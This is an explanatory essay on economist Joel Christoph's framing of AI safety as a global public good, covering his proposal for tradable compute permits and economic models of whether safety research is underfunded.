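# Joel Christoph on AI safety as a global public good

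## Joel Christoph and the idea of a global public good

AI safety is the work of keeping AI systems from doing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because people lose control of them. It includes research on training models to behave as intended, tests for dangerous abilities, and security against the theft of powerful models. This work costs money, and many of the people who benefit never contribute. A laboratory in California that finds a way to make models more reliable also protects people in Jakarta and Lagos. Economists call such things global public goods, and their standard prediction is that the world gets too little of them if everyone contributes only what suits them. If the prediction holds for AI safety, goodwill at companies and in governments will not produce enough of it, and someone has to work out who should pay for the rest.

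Joel Christoph, a French-Japanese economist, works on the rules and incentives that such an answer would need. He is a doctoral researcher in economics at the European University Institute in Florence. According to Salzburg Global's profile *Joel Naoki Christoph*, his research there is on "incentive-compatible" oversight of compute, the processing power used to train or run AI systems. Rules are incentive-compatible when each party does best for itself by following them. He earlier held fellowships at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival until it closed in 2024, and at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation that grew out of it. He has also consulted for the World Bank and the International Energy Agency. He is now a Technology and Human Rights Fellow at Harvard. Harvard Kennedy School's profile *Joel Naoki Christoph* calls him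 the founder of 10Billion.org, "a movement for global public goods", while Globethics' profile *Joel Christoph* calls him a co-founder. In 2026 he also holds a fellowship at the Economic Research Institute for ASEAN and East Asia in Jakarta, where he studies AI and the digital economy as regional public goods.

### The terms

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, which economists call non-rivalry, and from which nobody can easily be shut out, which they call non-excludability. Street lighting is the usual example, because the light that helps one person home also helps the next, and there is no practical way to switch it off for those who haven't paid. The word "public" refers only to these two properties. A place in a state school is therefore not a public good, since a child who takes it leaves one fewer for other children. A melody whistled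 in the street is a public good, even when the whistler is a private citizen.

A global public good is a public good that benefits people in most or all countries. The ozone layer, for example, protects people in both Chile and Norway from sunburn. In *Public goods*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, Pablo adds the class of intergenerational global public goods, which also benefit later generations. These are even harder to fund, because people who do not yet exist cannot contribute.

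A street of ten households shows how the problem arises. A lamp costs €300. The first lamp is worth €100 to each household, the second €50 and the third €20, so together the households value the three lamps at €1,000, €500 and €200. They should buy two, because a third would cost more than it is worth to all of them combined. But a household deciding alone compares the €300 price with its own €100 benefit and buys nothing, so the street stays dark. This is underprovision, which means supply below the level at which one more unit would cost as much as it is worth to everyone together.

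The households could try to fix this with a collection. If all ten contribute, each pays €60 for two lamps worth €150 to it. But a household that stays out while the other nine pay does better, because it gets €150 worth of light for nothing. Enjoying a good without helping to pay for it is called free-riding. A household can free-ride without malice, because it may reasonably think its own €60 will hardly affect the outcome. If enough households think this way, the collection fails.

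Voluntary funding of a public good does not always fail completely. A nurse who walks home at three in the morning might value the first lamp on her street at €400 and buy it whatever her neighbours did. A commenter on the forum post *X-risks are a tragedies of the commons* raised the same possibility for existential risks (dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects). These risks might be so neglected that even a selfish person would work to reduce them, and the free-rider argument assumes they are not. The objection is fair, and it weakens the prediction from nobody contributing to too few people contributing, as when the nurse's street has one lamp but should have two.

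The last term is externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people other than those who decide. A man who burns wet leaves in his garden considers the trip to the tip he saves, but not the smoke that gets into his neighbours' washing.

Externalities and public goods overlap, since anyone who buys a street lamp also benefits the neighbours, but they suggest different remedies. If smoke from a bonfire bothers the neighbours, the obvious step is to charge the person who lit it. Nobody is to blame for a lack of street lamps, so the residents have to find contributors. AI raises both problems, because developers can put strangers at risk by training dangerous systems and help them by publishing good safety methods.

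### How safety research fits

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training an AI system on people's judgements. A person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. A second model learns from many such choices to predict what people prefer, and the system then learns to behave in ways that model predicts people will prefer. Some goals are hard to write down as a formula, which is a safety problem, and the researchers presented the method as a way to give machines such goals. Within a few years developers across the industry were using versions of it to train chatbots.

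The method has both properties of a public good. One company's use of it did not leave less for others, and once the paper was published, OpenAI and DeepMind could not stop rivals in California or China from reading it. The two laboratories paid for the research, but much of the benefit went to companies and users who had paid nothing toward it.

The research in this example is a public good largely because it is published. A safety method that a company keeps to itself is still non-rival, but the company can exclude others from using it. The inputs to the research are private goods, since engineers' time and computing capacity used for one experiment cannot be used for another. The claim that safety research is a public good therefore holds most firmly for findings that are already openly available. How much of the rest of AI safety qualifies is a question for economic theory.

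### The idea before Christoph

The claim is older than the present AI industry. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who later founded the Future of Humanity Institute, made it in 2002 in *Existential Risks*, a survey of ways humanity might end. He wrote that reductions in existential risk are global public goods, so the market may supply too few of them. His survey already included a badly programmed superintelligence among the dangers. The idea then became common among people who work on such risks. Pablo's encyclopedia entry gives protection from existential risk as its example of an intergenerational global public good, citing the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020).

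The public good Bostrom describes is an outcome, a lower chance of catastrophe. Nobody can sell that outcome to some of humanity and withhold it from the rest, so it is non-excludable almost by definition. Later writers applied the term "global public good" more narrowly to AI safety and proposed ways to pay for it.

Ho and colleagues (2023) noted in a single footnote to *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that AI safety, as a public good, may get too little funding by default. They proposed an international Safety Project, a joint research body with exceptional compute, engineers and access to models, to which its members would contribute collectively. In the neighbouring footnote, they added that the project would publicise its safety findings for everyone, but member states could own its commercially valuable inventions together or license them cheaply. That gives governments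 a reason to join, because they would get the safety findings either way but would have to be members to share in the inventions.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), which proposes that governments insure the AI catastrophes that private insurers cannot cover, treats safety research itself as the public good. Developers would pay fees into the scheme, and safer developers would pay less, so all of them could use better safety methods. Each would still prefer that a competitor fund the research. The paper therefore recommends that the government use some of the revenue to top up developers' contributions, under a formula called quadratic finance. A project's total budget is calculated by adding the square roots of the contributions and squaring the sum. If one developer gives $9 million, the budget is $9 million and the government adds nothing. If nine developers give $1 million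 each, the roots, in millions, add up to 9 and the budget is $81 million, so the government adds $72 million to the same private total. The formula rewards broad support because developers are tempted to leave projects that help many of them for others to fund.

This proposal also shrinks the free-rider problem before trying to solve it. The possible victims of an AI disaster are too many to ever pool their money, but there are only a few frontier developers, and only they need to coordinate once the insurance scheme makes them bear the cost of risk.

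The fullest treatment of the framing came in March 2025 with *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), which draws on climate change, nuclear safety and global health to examine whether and how the concept helps with the challenges of advanced AI. Whether it helps at all is worth asking, because writers had by then used the label for two decades, mostly as a premise they stated in a sentence before moving on to their proposals.

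### What Christoph himself has written

Several others had thus argued before Christoph that AI safety is a global public good and will therefore attract too little money. This account of his views is based on one article, one short statement and the research descriptions on his institutional profiles. It does not draw on any forum posts.

Christoph's (2026) article *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, which the World Economic Forum published in February, is the most substantial of these. He proposes tradable permits for the compute used in high-stakes training runs. He writes that revenue from auctioning the permits can pay for auditing, the means of testing models and "safety-relevant public goods" in countries that so far lack them.

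This claim is narrower than the general thesis that safety as a whole is a global public good. Christoph claims only that some public goods matter for safety and that permit revenue could fund them. The phrase about countries that lack them even suggests that these goods are not global, because no country lacks a global public good once it exists. A published test for dangerous abilities is available in Nairobi on the day it appears in London, but Nairobi may lack a team that can run the test, the machines to run it on and access to the model. Those are national or regional capacities, and they seem to be what Christoph has in mind. His research in Jakarta, on regional public goods, is consistent with this reading.

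Christoph's diagnosis comes close to the economists' prediction that public goods will be underprovided. He observes that companies have signed hundreds of voluntary safety commitments, yet safety investment "remains largely discretionary" and good intentions have not changed the underlying incentives. But he does not attribute this to safety's benefits spilling across borders. His complaint about borders is that a few firms build the leading systems and most countries have no practical leverage over them. A reader can accept either this complaint or the claim that safety is a public good without accepting the other.

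In *Joel Christoph*, a short, undated statement on the Future of Life Institute's website, Christoph explains why he cares about existential safety and what he wants to study. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology. He starts with international agreements and institutions, and says that his earlier research on reforming the Bretton Woods institutions (the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank) made him more aware of how hard it is to cooperate on new technologies. He then turns to partnerships between governments and companies, which could act through joint research, standards, monitoring and enforcement. He also calls economic incentives and intellectual property regimes "crucial levers".

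The statement does not use the term "public good", but two of its items, joint research and intellectual property law, bear on the idea. Joint research pools contributions, much as in the Safety Project of Ho and colleagues. Intellectual property law determines who can be excluded from using an invention. A patent on a safety method would give its inventor a reason to develop it, but would also let the inventor keep others from using a method that ought to spread. Christoph does not say whether he favors stronger or weaker protection. As a list of research interests, the statement is good evidence that he approaches the subject through institutions and incentives, but it contains no argument about underfunding.

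His current projects have less to do with funding. At Harvard he studies what he calls algorithmic inevitability, the point at which relying on AI platforms for work, credit or information becomes so advantageous that opting out is no longer a real choice. Harvard Kennedy School's description of the project ends with the hope of "advancing the global public good". The phrase is singular and takes "the" because it means the welfare of humanity in general. It has nothing to do with rivalry or exclusion, so it does not support the economic thesis.

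Christoph has also written for Tech Policy Press, the journal *Information Polity* and Lawfare, which covers law and national security. His contributor pages at Lawfare and Tech Policy Press, both titled *Joel Christoph*, describe his field as mechanism design for AI oversight and frameworks for international cooperation. The Tech Policy Press page also lists compute governance. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that starts with a desired result and works out rules under which self-interested people will produce it.

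That way of thinking connects his texts better than the phrase "public good" does. Globethics, an ethics organisation, made him a fellow for 2026. In his project there, he plans a toolkit for checking the AI systems that public agencies use, and wants rules that make responsible compliance "easier than avoidance". In the World Economic Forum article, the permit system serves the same aim for AI developers.

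## His proposal for tradable compute permits

Christoph proposes a cap-and-trade system for the compute used in the largest AI training runs, the long computations that turn data into a new model. He takes the idea from climate policy. Under cap-and-trade, a regulator limits the total quantity of something, divides the total into permits, and lets firms buy and sell them. The European Union has run such a system for carbon emissions since 2005.

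### Why he counts compute

A permit market needs a unit, which for carbon is the tonne. For AI, compute is easier to measure than dangerous abilities. A regulator might prefer to ration those abilities, since they are what people fear, but experts disagree about what a given model can do and how much it matters. Cloud companies already log and bill customers' chip use by the hour, which Christoph likens to measuring carbon at the smokestack. The industry is also hard to hide because it uses so much electricity. Christoph cites an International Energy Agency estimate that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 and could pass 945 by 2030, roughly what Japan consumes.

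Others had made the case for regulating compute before him. Sastry, Heim and Belfield (2024) called it "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Outsiders can spot large data centres, suppliers can refuse to sell the chips, and inspectors can count them. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that a developer can also calculate a training run's compute before the run begins. A regulator can therefore ask for permits up front, which would be impossible if the permits depended on testing the model's abilities, because the model would not exist yet.

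### From the cap to the audit

The regulator first decides which runs are high-stakes. Christoph would use compute thresholds together with "related signals of capability", so a smaller run that looked unusually dangerous might also count. The regulator then caps the total compute available for these runs over some period. Developers need permits for the compute they use on them, but not for other runs, such as training a spam filter.

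The number of permits also depends on how safely the developer works. Independent evaluators assess its safeguards and the risk of misuse, and their findings help determine a risk multiplier that raises or lowers the permit requirement. In an example with invented numbers, a run needs 100 permits before adjustment, and each permit costs $100,000. A multiplier of 0.8 lowers the requirement to 80 permits, which cost $8 million, while a multiplier of 1.5 raises it to 150 permits, which cost $15 million. Even a developer that cares only about profit would therefore have reason to spend up to $7 million on safeguards that lower its multiplier from 1.5 to 0.8.

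The saving is the permit price, times the unadjusted number of permits, times the drop in the multiplier. If the price falls to $10,000, the same safeguards save only $700,000. So a regulator who issues too many permits, as the EU did with carbon at first, lowers the price and removes most of the incentive, even if the multiplier stays the same. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* summarises a model that its author developed with Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu, in which developers split their money between safety, which affects the chance of disaster, and performance, which helps them beat their rivals. Christoph's discount would refund part of what they spend on safety. But even $7 million may be too little to slow a laboratory racing towards a product worth billions, and the permit price would have to be much higher to do so.

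Developers can then trade permits. Suppose the safeguards would cost one developer $3 million and another $9 million. The first installs them, and the second is better off buying the extra permits. Christoph counts this as a strength, because trading lets developers comply at the lowest cost and steers compute to "the highest-value uses". The argument is sound for carbon, because a tonne does the same damage wherever it is emitted, so it makes sense to cut emissions where that is cheapest. Risk from AI is less interchangeable. The second developer has paid its $15 million but is still training a poorly guarded model, and the first developer's good security doesn't protect that model from theft.

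The market might also be thin. In *Trading Frictions in Dynamic Cap-and-Trade Markets*, Borri, Liu and colleagues (2026) found from 2.7 million transactions and compliance records that about 40% of operators in the EU carbon market do not trade in a given year. A compute permit market would have far fewer buyers and sellers, and a rich developer could hoard permits to keep a rival from training, a risk Christoph does not discuss.

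He would enforce the permits with random audits and escalating penalties, which are meant to make evasion cost more than compliance without the regulator having to watch every run as it happens. In the illustrative market, if a developer skips $10 million of permits and has a one-in-five chance of getting caught, the fine has to exceed $50 million for evasion to lose money on average. If the regulator halves the number of audits, the fine has to double.

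Christoph does not specify whether the cap limits compute itself or compute weighted by risk. If the regulator issues 2,000 permits, they cover twenty runs of the size above at an average multiplier of 1. If every developer lowers its multiplier to 0.8, the same permits cover twenty-five runs, and total compute rises by a quarter. That may be acceptable, since the runs are safer. But if developers want only twenty runs, they need just 1,600 permits, the other 400 go unsold, and both the permit price and the reward for safeguards collapse. The regulator could prevent this by withdrawing permits as multipliers fall, but it would then have to revise the supply whenever the evaluators changed their ratings.

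### Pricing a risk and paying for a shared good

Twenty runs averaging 100 permits would raise $200 million at auction, which Christoph wants to spend on auditors, test facilities and other safety-relevant goods in countries that lack them. He describes much of the world as a "price taker" in AI, a buyer too small to influence the terms. A country with its own auditors could at least judge the AI systems it imports, without paying to build its own. According to Globethics, Christoph also co-founded the Equiano Institute, which builds capacity for AI governance in Africa.

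He gives no formula for dividing the money among countries or for sharing the costs that the auction doesn't cover. His statement for the Future of Life Institute contains none either.

The scheme rewards developers for being careful and raises money, and a government could do either without the other. If it gave the permits away, developers would still want a low multiplier, because they could sell the permits they saved, but there would be no money for auditors in Nairobi. A flat fee of $10 million a run would raise the same $200 million but wouldn't reward careful developers.

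Only the second function has much to do with public goods. The multiplier addresses an externality, the danger that a developer's model poses to other people. It rewards a developer for using a good safety method but gives it no reason to publish the method. It may even encourage secrecy, since a rival without the method needs more permits. The auction revenue therefore has to fund the shared knowledge that free-riding leaves underfunded.

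That revenue depends on how many permits the regulator sells and what developers will pay for them, not on what the shared goods are worth. It also shrinks as developers become safer, even though a country with no auditors needs them just as much as before. With every multiplier at 0.8 and the price unchanged, the twenty runs bring in $160 million.

### Who would set the cap

Christoph writes of "a regulator" but does not say whose. If each country sets its own cap, developers can train wherever the cap is loosest. The revenue would go to the governments that hold the auctions, mostly the few that host frontier developers. Kenya or Indonesia would get a share only if the US or Chinese government chose to send one, which looks more like foreign aid than the leverage Christoph wants such countries to have.

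A single cap would need an international body. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that compute governance can support such bodies. His models include the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Similar inspectors could check whether a country respects the cap. Governments would still have to agree on its level, and each would be tempted to free-ride on the others' restraint.

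Christoph's main incentive for joining a coalition is mutual recognition of audits. Members would accept one another's audits, so a developer would need to pass only one. This is convenient for developers who already intend to comply, but it offers very little to a government that wants its own laboratories to catch up.

A coalition could put more pressure on countries outside it by refusing to sell them chips, which is possible because chips are excludable, as Sastry and colleagues noted. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* addresses the hardest case. According to its summary in Lawfare's *Latest in Cybersecurity & Tech*, China will reject any agreement to pace AI development that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. A permit auction could produce that result if American developers had more money to bid. The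 negotiators might have to reserve permits for Chinese developers regardless of other bids, and the permits would then no longer go to the highest bidder.

### The limits he concedes

Christoph writes that "compute is not harm" and presents permits as one layer alongside evaluations, incident reports and rules for particular uses of AI. He also names design problems he considers serious.

Developers may split their runs to stay under a compute threshold. If the threshold is 100 units, a developer can train a model with 60, stop, and continue with another 60 under a different project name. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends closing such loopholes by counting all the compute a developer uses to make a model, which would bring this total to 120. But to apply that rule, an inspector has to find out which runs contributed to the same model, and a cloud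 company's bill won't show that.

The threshold itself is harder to fix. Early rules counted the compute for pre-training, the first and formerly dominant stage, in which a language model learns from a huge body of text. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes two other uses of compute that have grown in importance since then. One is reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The other is test-time compute, the processing a finished model does to produce an answer. A training permit can cover reinforcement learning if the regulator writes the rules well, but it cannot cover test-time compute, which is used after training ends.

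*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute "a very imperfect proxy" for a model's risk and recommends against basing high-stakes decisions directly on it. Christoph's multiplier partly answers this objection by adjusting the raw compute count for evidence about safeguards. But it also brings back the subjective judgement that he wanted compute to replace. In the illustrative case, the same run costs $8 million or $15 million depending on the evaluators' judgement, so developers would have a $7 million incentive to look for lenient evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly warns that thresholds that create high demand for audits may tempt auditors to "churn out" poor ones.

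Timing is also a problem. The regulator can require permits before a training run because compute is predictable, but nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The evaluators would have to base the multiplier on the developer's security and previous models, or the regulator would have to adjust the permit requirement after the run. Christoph doesn't say which he has in mind.

He also worries that governments could use the monitoring system to surveil private innovation. In a commentary for Harvard Kennedy School's human rights centre, Christoph argues that people should treat privacy "like a finite budget", because each person can absorb only so much observation without losing autonomy. A meter that records chip-hours reveals little about what a company is working on, but an inspector looking for split runs needs to see much more, so checking for them increases the risk of surveillance.

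Christoph replies that "imperfect pricing still outperforms no pricing at all". He draws on banking as well as carbon pricing. Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, and more of it for riskier loans. They keep this rule even though banks have an interest in making their loans look safe.

The comparison shows that governments can tolerate a risk weight that firms try to game, but not that a bad price is always better than none. If the multiplier mostly rewarded good paperwork, developers would spend money on it that might have gone to security. If the cap pushed a dangerous training run to a country with no rules, the world could be worse off. Christoph's claim is plausible for a price that follows risk at least roughly, but his critics would want to know whether evaluators can produce one.

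### Cap-and-trade for efficiency

Another cap-and-trade plan from 2026 aims to cut AI's energy use and help smaller companies and academics compete with the largest companies, rather than to prevent catastrophe. It caps the power that companies use to run finished models for customers. It exempts training, on the grounds that a limit there would hurt research, whereas Christoph's permits cover only training.

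The plan gives its allowances away to keep companies from relocating to avoid paying for them. An efficient company gets more than it needs and sells the rest. Free allowances can still change behaviour, because a company that uses an allowance gives up the money from selling it. In a simple model, a company that uses x units of computation loses 1/x^k to poor performance, where k is a positive number, so each extra unit helps less than the last. If a unit costs a, the company does best with x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)). If it can also sell unused allowances at a price of b per unit, the best choice drops to x = (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)). With k = 1, a = 1 and b = 3, use falls from 1 to 0.5.

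The number of free allowances does not appear in the formula, so in this model a company economises just as much with free allowances as it would if it had bought them all. Christoph could therefore give his permits away too, which would reduce developers' incentive to move abroad while keeping the reward for safeguards. But without an auction, he would lose the money for countries that lack auditors.

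Christoph's article seems to have drawn no published replies, citations or forum discussion so far. *Compute governance*, an EA Forum list of posts that runs to November 2026, includes none by him. This lack of response doesn't show what readers think of the idea.

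## Economic theory on whether AI safety is underfunded

Christoph's permit auction would raise money for shared safety work. The auction would be unnecessary if countries paid for that work anyway, but they are tempted to let others pay, like the ten households with their street lamps. A small model shows how strong that temptation is.

### Ten countries

In an example with ten equal countries, a unit of safety work costs the country that funds it 1 and gives every country, including the funder, a benefit of 0.3. The total benefit is 3, but the funder gets back only 0.3. If all ten countries fund one unit each, every country receives 3, pays 1 and nets 2. If one country abstains while the other nine pay, it receives 2.7 and pays nothing. If no country funds anything, they all get 0.

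Whatever the others do, abstaining leaves a country 0.7 better off, so ten self-interested governments fund nothing.

A treaty helps, but only partly. Suppose each member funds one unit as long as the treaty leaves members better off than having no treaty. Three members would each get 0.9 for the 1 they spend, so they would stop funding. Four members would each get 1.2, a net gain of 0.2, and none would leave because the other three would then stop paying. A fifth member would gain by leaving, because the other four would keep paying and it would get 1.2 for free instead of a net 0.5. The treaty therefore settles at four members and four units, unless the members find a way to punish outsiders, such as refusing to sell them chips.

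Real countries are not equal. If one country gains 1.2 from a unit while the other nine still gain 0.3 each, it nets 0.2 by paying alone, so it pays and the other nine free-ride. Economists call a group with such a member "privileged". Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers might supply some AI safety this way, for instance by enforcing standards that mainly serve themselves, though great powers acting separately may also push each other to race.

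Supply can still be too low, as with the single lamp on the nurse's street. Suppose a second unit is worth 0.8 to the large country and 0.2 to each of the others. The large country won't spend 1 to get 0.8, so it stops at one unit, even though the second would be worth 2.6 to the world. A third unit, worth 0.4 to the large country and 0.1 to each of the others, would also be worth buying, because its total value is 1.3. The other nine countries could get both extra units, worth 0.3 to each of them, by paying the large country a total of 0.8, or about 0.09 each, but each would prefer that the other eight pay.

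### Which parts of AI safety fit the model

In the ten-country model, supply is the sum of every country's efforts, so it doesn't matter who funds a unit. Economists call such goods additive. Parts of AI safety are not additive, and the case for sharing the cost is different for those parts.

Grace (2016), in *Friendly AI as a global public good*, made an early attempt to classify the tasks involved in AI safety as types of public good. Writing for the research group AI Impacts, she used a scheme by the economist Scott Barrett and assumed that governments would lead the development of superintelligent AI. She put the technical problem of controlling such a system in the same class as asteroid defence, where one good effort protects everyone. She grouped holding back from a race, or from seizing the benefits for one country, with the non-use of nuclear weapons.

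Published research comes closest to being additive. A team in Seoul that publishes a test for dangerous abilities and a team in Toronto that publishes a training method both add to what developers everywhere can use, but each gets only a small share of the benefit. The free-rider prediction and the case for pooling money therefore both apply in full here.

Restraint by developers is a weakest-link good, because its level depends on the smallest effort. If nine laboratories hold back a dangerous system and the tenth releases it, the restraint of the nine protects nobody. The model can be changed to reflect this, so that every country gets 3 if all ten make the effort and nothing otherwise, while the effort still costs 1. A country that abstains when the others make the effort saves 1 but loses 3, so it gains nothing by free-riding. The countries do need confidence in one another, because one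 that makes the effort alone loses 1.

Money matters for a weakest-link good only when some country can't or won't keep up. If one of the ten countries gains just 0.5 from the good, the others can pay it the missing 0.5, which costs them less than 0.06 each and secures a benefit of 3. The same reasoning is a decent argument for spending Christoph's auction revenue on auditors in countries that lack them, if someone might train or run dangerous systems there.

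The calculation changes again if a laboratory can gain by releasing first. If doing so earned it 2.5, it would prefer that to the 2 it gets from joint restraint. Barrett's classification, which Grace follows, puts mutual restraint in a separate category. Countries don't have to finance it, because it consists of not doing something, but they do have to enforce it.

A single decisive technical solution would be a best-shot good, whose level depends on the largest single effort. If it costs 2 and is worth 3 to each of the ten countries, any of them would pay for it alone, and they only have to settle which one does. If it costs 5, no country will pay alone, but two can split the cost and gain 0.5 each, while the other eight gain 3 each without paying. Ten separate attempts would cost 50 for the same result. A joint laboratory, like the Safety Project that Ho and colleagues proposed, therefore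 makes most sense for an expensive best-shot good.

Whether technical safety research is underfunded depends largely on which class of public good it belongs to. Grace treats it as best-shot, which is the hopeful case. If safety depends on one solution, a rich government may fund it for its own benefit, and she expected governments to make a serious attempt as long as they were not racing. If safety builds up from thousands of small results, every funder faces the 0.3 problem. Blomquist and colleagues class breakthroughs in mathematical verification as best-shot, shared testing standards as additive, and basic monitoring in every country as weakest-link. So far the field looks more additive than best-shot, because developers combine training methods, tests and monitoring, none of which is reliable enough alone.

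### Private reasons to pay

Companies lose customers when their products fail, which gives them a reason to pay for safety whatever their rivals do. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to a language model and several competing firms that build on it. If a travel agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancellations, for example, the agency's reputation suffers, so it pays for extra safety training. Competition makes the firms spend more than would maximise their joint profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from the others.

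The provider's safety training, by contrast, benefits every firm that uses the model. The provider earns a return on it only through the access fees it negotiates, which don't capture the training's full value, so it may invest too little. Within one industry, the training resembles a public good like the street lamp, but free-riding is limited because the provider can exclude firms that don't pay.

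Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, where the private return on safety investment is weakest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less reason to invest when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, or when they fall on third parties. Its example is a person whom someone else depicts in fake intimate images. The victim was never a customer, so they can't respond by switching to a competitor.

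Customers also don't pay laboratories to prepare for failures of prevention. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that such preparation is a public good, because its benefits spread widely while its costs fall on whoever must slow down, restrict a release or keep staff on standby. The argument has no formal model, and its experimental support comes from climate games, in which players stop contributing when they don't know how much is needed to avert disaster. Mengesha proposes a public registry where laboratories, cloud companies and government agencies file in advance what they would do in particular emergencies. The registry would need much less money than a research fund.

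Secrecy gives companies another private reason to invest. Suppose a safety method costs 1 to develop and is worth 0.3 to each of ten developers. If the inventor can keep it secret and license it to the other nine for 0.2 each, it earns 1.8 in fees and gets 0.3 from its own use, for a net gain of 1.1. The research gets done, but a developer that finds the fee too high goes without a method that would cost nothing to share. When the danger is a catastrophe, this hurts the inventor too, since a rival's badly trained system could harm everyone. Blomquist and colleagues warn that simply demanding publication may lead companies to do less of the research, because they would bear the costs and expect to give the findings away.

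The third private reason is that much safety work also makes AI more capable. The 2017 method of training models on people's judgements, for instance, turned out to produce chatbots that people would pay for. Blomquist and colleagues call this the "safety-capability paradox". Better tools for understanding a model's inner workings may help people oversee it, but may also help developers build a more powerful one. Sharing such work can help a rival move faster, and a company can present ordinary product development as safety work.

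According to Blomquist and colleagues, some safety work is fairly separable from capabilities, including testing protocols, tools that detect harmful content, incident response plans and shutdown mechanisms. Research on making systems more reliable, or on supervising systems that outperform their supervisors, is much harder to separate. This division is convenient for funders because companies have commercial reasons to pay for the work that is hard to separate, while the separable work earns them little and so depends more on outside money.

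Separable work is also the easiest for rivals to share. Boeing and Airbus compete for orders but cooperate on safety information and standards, because a crash involving either company's aircraft scares passengers away from both. AI developers, and even rival governments, have a similar interest in common risk thresholds, ways to verify commitments, and some evaluations. They have less reason to share evaluations that reveal how to build a weapon.

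### How much would be enough

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones estimates the right amount for the United States. He starts from the roughly $10 million value that American agencies place on a life when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. How much of that to spend depends on whether spending reduces the risk.

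In his baseline case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of a decade. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. This calculation counts only people alive today. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the best policy is to spend 8.3% of GDP a year.

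A simple test shows when the answer is zero. Multiply three numbers:

- the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate (0.5 in the baseline),
- the number of years of spending (10),
- the amount people would pay to be rid of the removable risk, measured in years of GDP (0.6).

If the product is below 1, the optimal budget is zero. In the baseline it is 3. If spending were five times less effective, it would be 0.6, and the optimal budget would fall to zero.

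Nobody has measured how effective safety spending is, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. These results reflect the ranges he chose as much as real conditions, so a reader who thinks money can't buy much safety has reason to give more weight to the runs where optimal spending was zero.

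In an interview for Stanford's business school, Jones said the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now" (Gilson, 2026). One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year. The newest figures for actual spending cover only philanthropy. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest on the EA Forum, estimates each funder's yearly giving from the funder's announcements. Longview Philanthropy directed over $60 million in 2025, and the total on its website rose by $177 million in the first half of 2026, an annual rate of about $354 million. Macroscopic Ventures planned to give $100 million and the Survival and Flourishing Fund $20–40 million. Together, these three come to a little under $500 million a year. Other donors, companies and governments also spend money, but even ten times the three funders' total would be less than 2% of $310 billion.

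In the EA Forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, Impatient_Longtermist (2025) interprets Jones's result as a shortfall of more than three orders of magnitude (OOMs), or a factor of 1,000. If Jones's assumptions are about right, AI safety is badly underfunded, but the result doesn't explain why.

Free-riding between countries is a poor explanation for the American part of the gap. Jones counts only what the United States would gain and what it would pay. In his baseline, the United States is like the large country that gains 1.2 from a unit, and it should spend 15.8% of GDP even if no other country contributes. If the US government spends less, it may think the risk is smaller than 1%, doubt that the money would work, lack enough researchers to hire, or just be slow.

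The same test shows where free-riding would begin, although Jones doesn't work out this case. If the United States were split into ten equal countries, a year's GDP in one of them would buy roughly a tenth as much safety, so the product would fall from 3 to 0.3 and each country, deciding alone, would spend nothing. Their citizens would face the same danger as before, and together they would still want to spend 15.8%. Jones's figures therefore support the free-rider argument better for small economies such as Denmark or Kenya than for the United States.

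Developers' contributions to a shared safety fund are a smaller test of free-riding. The fund that leading AI developers set up with philanthropic partners in late 2023 has just over $10 million, according to *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* by the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body. Free-riding could explain a sum that small, but so could companies preferring to pay their own safety teams. Better evidence of free-riding would be a developer cutting its contribution when others raised theirs, or offering to pay more if the rest did the same.

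Jones points to the laboratories' "huge externalities" and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research. In the interview, he describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma in which each laboratory thinks slowing down alone would change nothing.

### Free-riding or rivalry

A laboratory may neglect safety because it expects others to provide it, which is free-riding, or because it wants to beat its competitors. Funding safety research may not change the laboratory's behavior in the second case. Several models from 2026 are meant to separate these two motives.

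*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. When the same total resources are split among more firms, more of the total goes to speed. In a large enough market, firms race even though reaching AGI would, on average, leave them worse off.

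Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three laboratories competing for a commercial prize, where a catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. They get through the most dangerous stage of development in 18 months when they race, but would take 69 months under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit. Each goes too fast partly because it bears only a share of the danger it creates (the externality) and partly because it wants the prize. Gan attributes 65% of the extra catastrophe risk to the prize if racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and 44% if that chance is 25%.

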